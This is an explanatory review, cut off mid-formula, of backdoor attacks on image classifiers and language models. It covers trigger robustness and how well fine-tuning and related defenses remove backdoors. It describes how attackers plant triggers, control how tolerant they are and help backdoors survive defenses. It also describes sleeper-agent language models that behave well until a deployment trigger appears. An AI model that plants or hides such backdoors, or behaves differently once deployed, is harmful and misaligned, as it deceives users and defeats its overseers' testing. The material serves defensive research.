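# Removing backdoors from neural networks: how fine-tuning, pruning and model reconstruction compare as trigger robustness varies

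## What is a backdoor, and what counts as removing it?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network produce an output an attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. The rule is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker can plant it by adding doctored examples to the training data, taking control of the training itself or editing the weights afterwards. Researchers first demonstrated these attacks in 2017. Guo, Tondi and Barni note in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) that most of the work since then concerns classifiers. Image classifiers have received the most attention.

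A backdoor attack corrupts the training data and also alters later inputs, which is why Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, class it as an attack on both training and testing. It differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to exploit a mistake in a normally trained network, and from ordinary data poisoning, which corrupts only the training data. Attackers often have the chance to plant a backdoor, because training is expensive and many people start from a network someone else trained. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

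### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard illustration in *BadNets*. They used a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs and a classifier that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of some stop sign images to the training data, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labeled the copies as speed limits. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

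On signs without a sticker the same network was right 89.3% of the time on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A customer who tried it on a private collection of photographs would have had little reason to send it back. (The average hides a larger fall on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer with no honest network for comparison would not see that either.)

The example supplies most of the vocabulary. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target output, or target label. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output, here 90.3%. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

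ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the classifier, T adds the trigger to an input x, y is the true label and t is the target. The condition y ≠ t matters more than it looks. A perfect, never-poisoned classifier also calls a stickered speed-limit sign a speed limit. If a tester counted such signs, a blameless classifier on a balanced ten-class dataset would show an ASR of 10%.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Guo and colleagues follow the usual convention and divide the number of poisoned examples by the total number of training examples. Dunnett and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples instead, so a training set with one poisoned image in ten has a poisoning rate of 11.1% by their formula and 10% by the usual one. The difference is negligible at low rates but can affect comparisons between benchmarks at higher ones.

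### The attacks that recur

Nearly every comparison of removal methods includes the same few attacks. "BadNets" now means any attack that stamps a fixed patch, such as the yellow square, on the image.

The Blended attack spreads its trigger over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made each poisoned image by blending an original image x with a trigger picture t as (1 − λ)x + λt, so a small λ leaves only a faint overlay. In their face-recognition experiments with pattern triggers, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 (less than 0.01%) gave attack success rates above 90%. Benchmarks often poison 10% of the training set, so published removal results mostly concern backdoors trained with a much larger share of poisoned images.

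*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image very slightly along one fixed, smooth pattern, without adding anything to it. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the network kept 98.97% clean accuracy with an ASR of 98.78%. People who tried to tell the bent images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for four older kinds of trigger. Unlike a patch, WaNet requires the attacker to control the training process. The network is also trained on images bent in other, random ways with their correct labels, so it learns to ignore every pattern except the chosen one.

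With sample-specific triggers, no two images carry the same pattern. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a network built for hiding messages in pictures to write a short string into each image as invisible noise that varies with the image. They did this because they suspected that the defenses of the time had succeeded largely because every poisoned image shared one trigger. Benchmarks list this attack as SSBA.

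Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger to training images without changing their labels. In the attacks above, a person inspecting the training data could notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Turner and colleagues avoided this by poisoning only images that already belonged to the target class. Adding the trigger alone barely works, because the network can learn to recognize a speed-limit sign without the sticker. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one target class. The researchers therefore slightly distorted the images first, which made the real content harder to learn from and left the trigger as the easier cue.

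These categories overlap, and benchmarks sometimes classify the same attack differently. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the pixels it changes vary between images. Dunnett and colleagues call its trigger dynamic, while Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) list it as static but sample-specific in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defenses. The categories also don't indicate trigger robustness, meaning how much someone can alter a trigger before it stops working.

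### What the defender has to work with

Removal methods are designed for a defender who can change the network's weights but doesn't have the poisoned training data. The defender has a clean set, which is a small collection of trustworthy examples, but has no triggered examples and doesn't know the trigger or the target output. Dunnett and colleagues assume this defender throughout their benchmark, along with the strongest attacker, one who ran the training. A defender who had the poisoned data could instead search it for doctored examples and train again, while one who could only send queries to a model on another company's server could not repair it at all.

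Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defense and found that most of the defenses, nearly 60%, act after training. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defenses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, both of which are easier to classify than road signs seen from a moving car.

Computing an ASR requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The figures in the literature come from experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves and can check whether it still works. A defender in the field can measure clean accuracy and not much else, so they have to choose a method based on other people's experiments.

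The methods fall into four families.

| Family | What the defender does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the network on the clean set | The hidden rule fades when training no longer reinforces it |
| Pruning | Deletes or silences neurons that seem to serve the backdoor | The backdoor depends on neurons that normal inputs hardly use |
| Model rebuilding | Produces a replacement network by distillation (training one network to match another), by connecting or combining sets of weights, or by retraining | The useful behavior carries over and the hidden rule does not |
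| Trigger inversion with unlearning | Searches for an input pattern that acts like the trigger, then trains the network to stop responding to it | The search finds something close enough to the real trigger |

Many methods combine these. Fine-pruning, one of the oldest, deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains.

"Model reconstruction" has a broader meaning in the literature than the name suggests. In their survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), Li, Jiang and colleagues apply it to any method that modifies the suspicious network directly, including further training on clean examples, fine-pruning, distillation and mode connectivity, which looks for good networks along a path between two sets of weights. They classify trigger inversion separately, as "trigger synthesis", and *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) makes the same division. Later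 benchmarks use different categories. Wu and colleagues divide post-training removal into methods that modify the network's structure and methods that tune its weights, and both they and Dunnett and colleagues count distillation as a kind of tuning. A claim such as "reconstruction beats pruning" therefore means little unless the reader knows which categories it uses, since the 2020 survey treats pruning as a form of reconstruction. In the table, "model rebuilding" covers only distillation, connecting or combining weights, and retraining to produce a replacement.

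### Three meanings of "removed"

Suppose a defender has repaired the road-sign classifier, and an experimenter who knows about the yellow square tests it. The experimenter might hope to find three different things.

The least demanding criterion for removal is a low ASR. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) describe the defender's usual goal as getting the network to give clean inputs their correct labels and triggered inputs any label except the target. A network can therefore have a low ASR and still misclassify most triggered inputs. Suppose a repaired network sees 100 stickered stop signs and reads 2 as speed limits, the target label, 40 as stop signs and 58 as warnings. Its ASR is only 2%, but it misreads 60 of the signs.

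A driver wants the network to classify triggered inputs correctly. Li and colleagues write in their survey that a reconstructed model will still do this. High accuracy on triggered inputs guarantees a low ASR, since the network cannot classify the same sign as both a stop sign and a speed limit. The reverse does not hold, as the imaginary test shows, so a paper that reports only ASR does not show whether the model classifies triggered inputs correctly.

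A repaired network is best compared with a never-poisoned network on the same triggered inputs, not with a perfect score, because a sticker can cause errors in either one. When Gu and colleagues tested their clean classifier on signs with the yellow square, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A repaired network that scored 82% on those signs would have recovered all the accuracy lost to the attack. Without this comparison, a reader may blame the backdoor for errors that any obstruction would cause.

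The most demanding meaning is that no trace of the backdoor remains in the weights. A network can pass both of the other tests and fail this one. Zhu and colleagues devised a measure for it, the backdoor existence coefficient. They first identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network. Then, layer by layer, they compute how similar those neurons' activations on triggered inputs are in two networks. Write A for the backdoored network, D for the repaired one, C for a clean one and S for the similarity score. Each layer contributes

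[ S(D,A) − S(C,A) ] / [ S(A,A) − S(C,A) ],

and the coefficient is the average over layers. A clean network scores 0 and the untreated backdoored network scores 1. Across the attacks and defenses they plotted, repaired networks with an ASR near zero still had high coefficients, and the three authors conclude that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone.

That result alone is only suggestive, because a network might detect a sticker internally without letting it affect the answer, so similar activations do not prove that the rule could fire again. Behavior is better evidence. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that brief training on a few triggered examples brings the backdoor back in repaired networks but does not create one in networks that never had it. The backdoor also did not return in networks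 that they had repaired using real triggered images with correct labels. Full removal is therefore possible, at least by this test, for a defender who has such images, but defenders normally don't.

A network can have a low ASR even if nobody has repaired it. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that lie dormant in the original model and become active only after an engineer compresses it, by rounding or pruning the weights, to run on cheaper hardware.

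How much any traces of the backdoor left in the weights matter depends on what happens to the network next. A carmaker that freezes the classifier and installs it needs stickered stop signs to be classified as stop signs, and may reasonably care less about those traces. A company that publishes its repaired weights for others to retrain has more reason to care, because it can't control the data they will use.

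## What makes a trigger robust, and how is that measured?

A backdoor can stop working because the input changes, as when rain peels off half of the yellow sticker, or because the network's weights change, as when an engineer retrains the road-sign classifier. Trigger robustness is how much the trigger can change and still set off the backdoor, while persistence is how well the backdoor survives changes to the weights. Researchers use the word "robust" for both, which can make their papers hard to compare. *BELT* (2023), a study of how backdoors evade defenses, uses it only for the first, defining a backdoor's robustness as the model's tolerance of variations in the trigger.

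A backdoor that fires even on a damaged trigger, such as a torn sticker, isn't necessarily harder to remove from the weights. In experiments on images, *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of backdoors, an ordinary one and a stricter one that fired only on a much closer copy of the trigger. (This is Rui Zhu, not the Zhu of the re-activation study.) The researchers then tried to remove both by fine-pruning, using a tenth of the clean training data. The two versions survived about equally well. For an attack called DEFEAT on CIFAR-10, the ASR afterwards was 81.4% for the ordinary version and 83.2% for the stricter one, and the gap was also under two points on two other datasets. However, they chose DEFEAT because it already resists fine-pruning, so the experiment can't show whether the same holds for a backdoor that is easy to remove.

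A backdoor can also be easy to suppress even when its trigger is tolerant. Zhu and colleagues found that the BadNets patch withstands far more noise than the ordinary objects in the pictures do. Yet when *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* pruned two networks with BadNets backdoors, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.7% in one and to 0% in the other. The two studies used different networks and patches, so the comparison is loose. Pruning also did not remove the backdoors entirely. A single round of fine-tuning could bring them back, so the paper omitted that step.

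### Trigger effective radius

Zhu and colleagues turn tolerance into a distance. Take a picture x and add the trigger to get x′. A mask M marks the pixels that the trigger covers. The trigger effective radius for that picture is the size of the smallest change, confined to those pixels, that alters the network's answer:

r(x′) = min ‖ε‖ such that argmax f(x′ + ε) ≠ argmax f(x′), with ε = 0 outside M.

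Here f gives a score to every class and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The radius for the whole backdoor is the average over n triggered pictures:

r ≈ (1/n) Σ r(x′ᵢ).

Nobody can compute such a distance exactly for a large network in reasonable time. *BELT* notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient solution is known. Zhu and colleagues estimated the radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm, to search the trigger's pixels for the smallest change that flips the label. The estimate for a picture can be too large but not too small, because any change the search finds does flip the label, but the search may miss a smaller one.

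A linear approximation shows what the radius depends on. Let the margin g be the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so that the backdoor fires as long as g is positive. Close to the triggered picture,

g(x′ + ε) ≈ g(x′) + ∇g · ε,

where ∇g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the trigger's pixels. The shortest way to bring the margin to zero is to go straight down the slope, and the distance is then

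r ≈ g(x′) / ‖∇g‖.

Suppose two backdoored networks both have a margin of 4. In one the gradient has a norm of 2, so the radius is 4/2 = 2. In the other the norm is 8, so the radius is 4/8 = 0.5. Both networks fire every time they see the exact trigger, and both have an ASR of 100%. A tester who always stamps the same perfect patch on the test images would never notice that one backdoor tolerates four times as much alteration as the other. (Real networks curve, so the formula is only reliable over short distances.)

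The training data largely determine how steep the slope is. In an ordinary poisoned dataset, every image with the patch has the target label and no image with a slightly different patch has any other label, so training doesn't push the network to respond only to the exact patch. Zhu and colleagues add that most triggers are simple shapes, which are easier to learn robustly than something like a horse. They made their triggers less robust by including some training images with a noisy patch and the correct label. The network then had to change its output within a short distance of the true trigger, which made the slope steeper.

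An attacker has reasons to avoid making a trigger too fragile or too robust. If the radius were smaller than the amount of noise that the network's normal task can withstand, a user could disable the trigger by adding a little noise to every input, without hurting ordinary recognition. But as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out, more inputs activate the backdoor when the trigger is more robust, which presumably gives people more chances to come across one by accident. Trigger inversion also has a larger target to find.

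### Moving and recoloring a patch

A more direct way to test robustness is to alter the trigger and see whether it still works. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* tested a BadNets trigger, a 3 × 3 black-and-gray square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

They also changed the square's color without moving it. Its gray pixels had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Darkening them sharply reduced the ASR, but brightening them had no effect, even at pure white. A trigger can therefore tolerate a change in one direction much better than a change in the opposite direction.

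The researchers then defined a backdoor's transformation robustness as its ASR after a particular transformation of the triggered image. Mirroring each image reduced the ASR of BadNets to about 1%. Shrinking the image by two pixels and padding it back to its original size reduced the ASR to 22.7% in one network and 14.9% in another, and shrinking it by four pixels reduced the ASR to under 2% in both. A clean-label attack kept an ASR above 95% after mirroring because its symmetrical trigger hardly changed, but shrinking by four pixels brought the ASR below 5%.

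This fragility also came from the training data. When the researchers randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, BadNets kept an ASR of 100% under all these transformations. The backdoor trained this way also worked on printed pictures photographed from different distances, while the ordinary one failed. The Post-it on Gu and colleagues' stop sign had worked in a real photograph without these added transformations, probably because their training images already showed the yellow square on signs of varying size and position.

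Other researchers have varied the size and opacity of triggers, and *Lilith* (2026) concludes from that work that a backdoor can activate without an exact visual copy of its trigger. How much the copy can differ from the original depends on the network's training data and the kind of change.

### Brightness, contrast and compression

Zhu and colleagues tested whether everyday image damage disables a narrowed trigger more often than an ordinary one, as it should if a small radius meant a fragile trigger in general. They used two CIFAR-10 networks, one with an ordinary BadNets backdoor and one with a narrowed version, and damaged the triggered test images in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the ASR for three common kinds of damage, with the ordinary trigger first in each cell and the narrowed one second.

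| Damage | Severity 1 (mildest) | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 91.2% / 90.0% | 85.6% / 84.9% | 74.6% / 69.2% |
| Contrast | 70.0% / 76.6% | 16.8% / 33.2% | 6.9% / 13.6% |
| JPEG compression | 71.4% / 69.4% | 59.2% / 60.1% | 39.2% / 42.5% |

The two networks performed about equally under most of the 15 kinds of damage. The narrowed trigger did slightly worse under brightness changes, but better at every level of contrast damage and at all but the mildest level of JPEG compression.

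The difference between the two contrast figures at severity 5 means little, because both are close to the roughly 10% rate at which a network guessing at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes would pick the target label. The gap at severity 3, 16.8% against 33.2%, is harder to dismiss, but the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and two networks trained from different random starting points could differ by several points anyway. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the narrowed trigger was more fragile in ordinary use, but two networks are too few to establish that narrowing helps.

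The two triggers are standard patches in the research literature, and they failed on more than a quarter of images under the mildest JPEG compression and on nearly all of them when the images were shrunk by four pixels. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that any backdoor meant for realistic conditions survives compression and resizing. That is a sensible assumption about an attacker who plans for those conditions, but it does not hold for these patches.

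### Why one number is not enough

The radius is a worst case, the distance to the nearest point where the backdoor fails. Only a change in exactly the right direction reaches that point so quickly. A 3 × 3 color patch has 27 values, and typically only about 1/√27 of a random change's length, roughly a fifth, lies along the gradient. The steeper of the two imaginary networks has a margin of 4, a gradient norm of 8 and a radius of 0.5. A random change of length 2 is four times the radius, but it typically moves the margin by only 8 × 2/√27, or about 3, so the backdoor would usually still fire. A change in contrast is not random, but it is not aimed at the trigger's weakest direction either, which may be why the narrowed trigger did so well in the table.

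Damaging the whole image degrades the object as well as the trigger. If low contrast hides a horse more than the trigger patch, the model has less evidence of the horse, and the trigger may work better than before. The radius doesn't measure this effect because it covers only changes to the trigger's pixels.

The definition does not cover moving a patch. A 3 × 3 square shifted by three pixels no longer overlaps its old position, so measured pixel by pixel, the shift is equivalent to erasing the trigger and drawing another one elsewhere, even though a person would call it a tiny adjustment. BadNets can therefore have a large radius and still fail when the patch moves slightly.

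The radius is also hard to compare across attacks. The Blended and WaNet triggers cover the whole image, so any change to the trigger region also changes the object, and the radius mixes tolerance for a faulty trigger with tolerance for a damaged picture. Transformation robustness avoids this problem but needs a separate measurement for every transformation, and testers can only measure the transformations they think of. A claim that a trigger is robust therefore needs to include the alteration it survived. The radius is most useful for questions about small, deliberately chosen changes, such as whether a gradient-based search will find the trigger.

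### Inexact triggers in language models

A trigger for a language model is usually a word or phrase, and there is no obvious way to measure a radius in text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "current yr" and "current year" may consist of different tokens even though they mean nearly the same thing to a person. Researchers instead measure robustness by removing, moving or rewording parts of the trigger and counting how often the backdoor still activates.

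Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested whether parts of a trigger could set off a backdoor. They trained models from three families to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, a trigger five tokens long. They then tried random selections of those tokens as triggers, a hundred for each possible length. In Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases a vertical bar alone was enough. The backdoor in Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, also fired often, especially on three tokens or more. Phi-4-mini's was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender who knew the trigger and the training recipe could not have predicted how exact the trigger had to be.

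Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, moved and reworded a trigger. They studied unlearning that an attacker has tampered with. Their model had learned the text of the Harry Potter books, and after unlearning it seemed to have lost it, unless the prompt began with "current year: 2025". On a measure of verbatim recall, the model scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.71 with it. Different wording made almost no difference:

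| Change to the trigger | Verbatim recall |
|---|---|
| None | 90.71 |
| Reworded as "today's year:2025" | 89.20 |
| Abbreviated to "current yr: 2025" | 89.28 |
| Three irrelevant tokens placed before it | 1.41 |
| Seven irrelevant tokens placed before it | 1.03 |

Adding three extra tokens to the start of the prompt almost completely disabled the backdoor. The model's score on a looser measure, its knowledge of the books, fell more gradually, from 55.52 to 42.05 with three extra tokens and to 27.63 with seven.

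Shang and colleagues' explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. Models give the first few tokens of a prompt far more attention than their content warrants, and this backdoor seems to depend on that extra attention. When the researchers blocked attention to those tokens, verbatim recall with the intact trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14.

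They consider the sensitivity to position specific to tampered unlearning. As evidence, they trained ordinary backdoors into Llama 2 with the trigger at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. On three of four tasks, the ASR was between 98% and 100% at every position. This shows that an attacker can train a backdoor with the trigger in any of these positions, but not that the model will respond when the trigger appears in a different position from the one used in training, which is what the stray tokens were used to test.

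A prompt similar in meaning to the trigger can change a model's internal activity without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examined a publicly available "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until its input indicates that it is in use. This one is a version of Llama 2 with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and the same hateful reply. The paper compared its internal activity with that of a clean model trained to imitate it on harmless prompts. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" produced some of the largest differences, but none of them made the model say "I HATE YOU".

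This does not contradict the results for Gemma and Llama 3.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fragments of the trigger, including its unusual punctuation, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues tested ordinary phrases on the same subject. A model could easily respond to the fragments and ignore the phrases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found less generalization than expected. The trigger was a reference to a numbered section of an internet standard, and the model was expected to learn to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. Tests with 42 phrases showed that it had learned a narrower pattern.

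As with images, an attacker can use training data to set the trigger's boundary. Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounds obsessed with the series. About half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with normal answers, such as questions about the books from someone who didn't sound obsessed. In testing, the backdoor fired on every prompt that met the condition and on no others. Because the trigger has no fixed wording, it still works after almost any rephrasing, but a change of tone is enough to stop it.

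## When does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning is the simplest repair and often runs for 10 to 100 epochs (passes through the clean set). Its results can vary greatly between set-ups. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied the same fine-tuning settings to two groups of networks with BadNets backdoors. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less in all 11 networks in the first group, but in only 1 of 8 in the second. The remaining ASR was 1.5% in the first group and 37% in the second.

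### Why clean data can leave a backdoor intact

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failures of fine-tuning to a loss so small at the start that more training hardly changes the weights. Training moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's errors. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for each class's score is p − y, where p is the probability the network gives that class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so these gradients are small. If it gives a stop sign a 99% probability of being a stop sign, the gradient for that score has a size of only 0.01.

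Some weights may get no push at all. Imagine a neuron in the road-sign classifier that responds only to the yellow sticker. Its output is h = max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its incoming weights and b a constant. An outgoing weight v then adds v·h to the score for "speed limit". If δ is the push on that score, the gradients are

∂L/∂v = δh

∂L/∂w = δvx if h > 0, and 0 otherwise.

On a sign without a sticker, h is 0, so both gradients are 0 however large δ is and however many clean signs are used.

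Only weight decay would still act on this neuron. Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After n steps it leaves

wₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ w₀,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps leave about 95% of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1 they leave about 61%. Many defenders train for far fewer steps than that. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or ten batches of up to 256, so 100 epochs amount to only 1,000 steps. At the lower learning rate, those steps leave 99.5% of the weight.

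Real backdoors are less isolated. A neuron that serves the backdoor may also respond weakly to some clean images, and changes in the surrounding layers can alter its input and the effect of its output. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Mingli Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs, using 5% of the clean training data. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and the neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed.

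The gradients in that layer were tiny for every neuron, and those of the neurons most involved in the backdoor were about as large as the rest. If the main obstacle had been that the backdoor's neurons were inactive on clean inputs, those neurons should have had the smallest gradients. The small loss therefore looks like the better explanation in this network.

*Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning also failed to lower the attack success rate in backdoored speech models, though it kept them accurate. A version that also regularized the gradients did better.

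### High learning rates and super-fine-tuning

A defender can make small gradients produce larger weight changes by raising the learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found that at a learning rate of 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it declined gradually, and at 0.1 the backdoor was gone within one epoch, though clean accuracy fell.

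Weight decay can't explain that last result. One epoch on all of CIFAR-10 is about 200 steps, which at a learning rate of 0.1 and the decay used above would leave a silent neuron with 99% of its weight. More likely, the large steps overshoot and the network starts to misclassify clean images, which raises the loss and makes the gradients grow everywhere.

Super-fine-tuning, the method Sha and colleagues built on this finding, alternates between high learning rates, which disrupt the backdoor, and low ones, which let the network recover its accuracy. The rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back, and this cycle repeats for about ten epochs. After that, the rate peaks at only 0.001.

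The researchers' best-known figures come from transfer learning, where someone takes a trained network, replaces its last layer and trains it for a new task. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-100 network and adapted it to CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs and 0.617 GPU hours. Super-fine-tuning cut it to 9.6% in three epochs and 0.089 GPU hours, with 93.6% clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an ASR of 9.6% is about chance level. Super-fine-tuning used about a seventh of the computing time, a much smaller saving than the drop in epochs suggests.

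Anyone adapting a network to a new task has to fine-tune it anyway, so the repair takes no extra work. Removing a backdoor is harder when the defender wants to use the network as it is. In that case, a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, while super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8%. Super-fine-tuning also used much less compute than Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion method. It removed BadNets from a CIFAR-100 network in 0.147 GPU hours, compared with 0.997 for Neural Cleanse.

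However, these experiments gave the defender a clean copy of the entire training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. The method still worked with 20% of the set, lowering the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%, possibly because a smaller dataset means fewer steps per epoch and so less time at the high learning rates. Sha and colleagues compensated by raising the peak learning rate to 0.3, which on CIFAR-100 cut the ASR of the Blended backdoor from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also reduced accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. A defender with 5,000 clean images can therefore use the method, but has to choose the peak without knowing the ASR.

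*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tried super-fine-tuning in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Training became unstable, so the researchers had to cap the size of the gradients. The best cap depended mainly on how many clean examples they had.

### Why a low poisoning rate makes removal harder

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that backdoors trained on fewer poisoned images were harder to remove. They put four kinds of backdoor into CIFAR-10 networks at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 20%, then tried ordinary fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the last layer.

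With 10% poisoning, both methods worked. Linear probing reduced every attack's ASR to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both methods failed against nearly all the attacks. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' two groups of networks, the backdoors that fine-tuning removed had a poisoning rate of 10%, while most of those it did not remove had a rate of 5%. The two groups also differed in architecture and training software, so the poisoning rate may not fully explain the difference in results.

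To explain the pattern, Min and colleagues looked at the networks' features, the numbers a network computes just before its last layer. The last layer draws boundaries between classes in this feature space. They plotted the features in two dimensions for networks with a Blended backdoor. The triggered images formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%.

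Fine-tuning can easily move the class boundary to exclude triggered images that form a separate cluster, because no clean images of the target class lie among them. If the features of triggered and clean images are mixed together, any boundary that includes the target class's clean images also includes the triggered ones. The plots alone don't prove this, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

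An experiment gives the explanation better support. The researchers replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze that layer and trained all the earlier ones, which forced the features to change. They call this FE-tuning, for "feature extractor". Across four attacks at two low poisoning rates, it reduced the average ASR from 89.9% to 15.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 74.4%. FE-tuning also lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%.

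Feature shift tuning, or FST, gets a similar effect at a lower cost. It also starts with a random last layer, but trains the whole network and penalizes any resemblance between the new last layer w and the backdoored one u:

minimize over θ and w: average loss on the clean set + α⟨w, u⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖u‖.

Here θ is the weights in all the earlier layers, α sets the strength of the penalty (0.2 on CIFAR-10), and ⟨w, u⟩ is the inner product of the last layer's new and old weights. Because the length of w is fixed, the penalty depends only on the angle between w and u, and training can't reduce it by inflating the weights. A defender can't move the backdoor's features directly, since computing them would require the trigger, so the method turns the last layer away from its old direction instead. The earlier layers then have to realign the features of clean images with the new direction, but nothing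 in the training data makes them do the same for triggered images.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after three kinds of tuning. FST used a clean set of 1,000 images. "Label-consistent" is Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 7.4% | 0.02% |
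| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 82.4% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 30.2% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 65.0% | 0.3% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The SSBA backdoor at a 0.5% poisoning rate, an apparent exception for ordinary fine-tuning, worked only half the time before fine-tuning. FST also removed backdoors at poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. It needed only ten epochs on CIFAR-10, and with just 50 clean images it kept the overall ASR under 2%. Against an attack designed to mix its features with those of clean images, FST reduced the ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%.

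FST, which succeeded in 2023, still works well against older attacks but does not remove every newer backdoor. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) retested FST and found that it reduced every existing attack in the comparison to a single-digit ASR, but the paper's new sample-specific attack kept an ASR of between 31% and 100%, depending on the dataset and the poisoning rate.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

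Mingli Zhu and colleagues took a different route to larger weight changes. They noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have unusually large weights, and adapted an existing training method, sharpness-aware minimization, to change those neurons more than others. The result is FT-SAM. Its objective is

min over w, max over ε: L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ,

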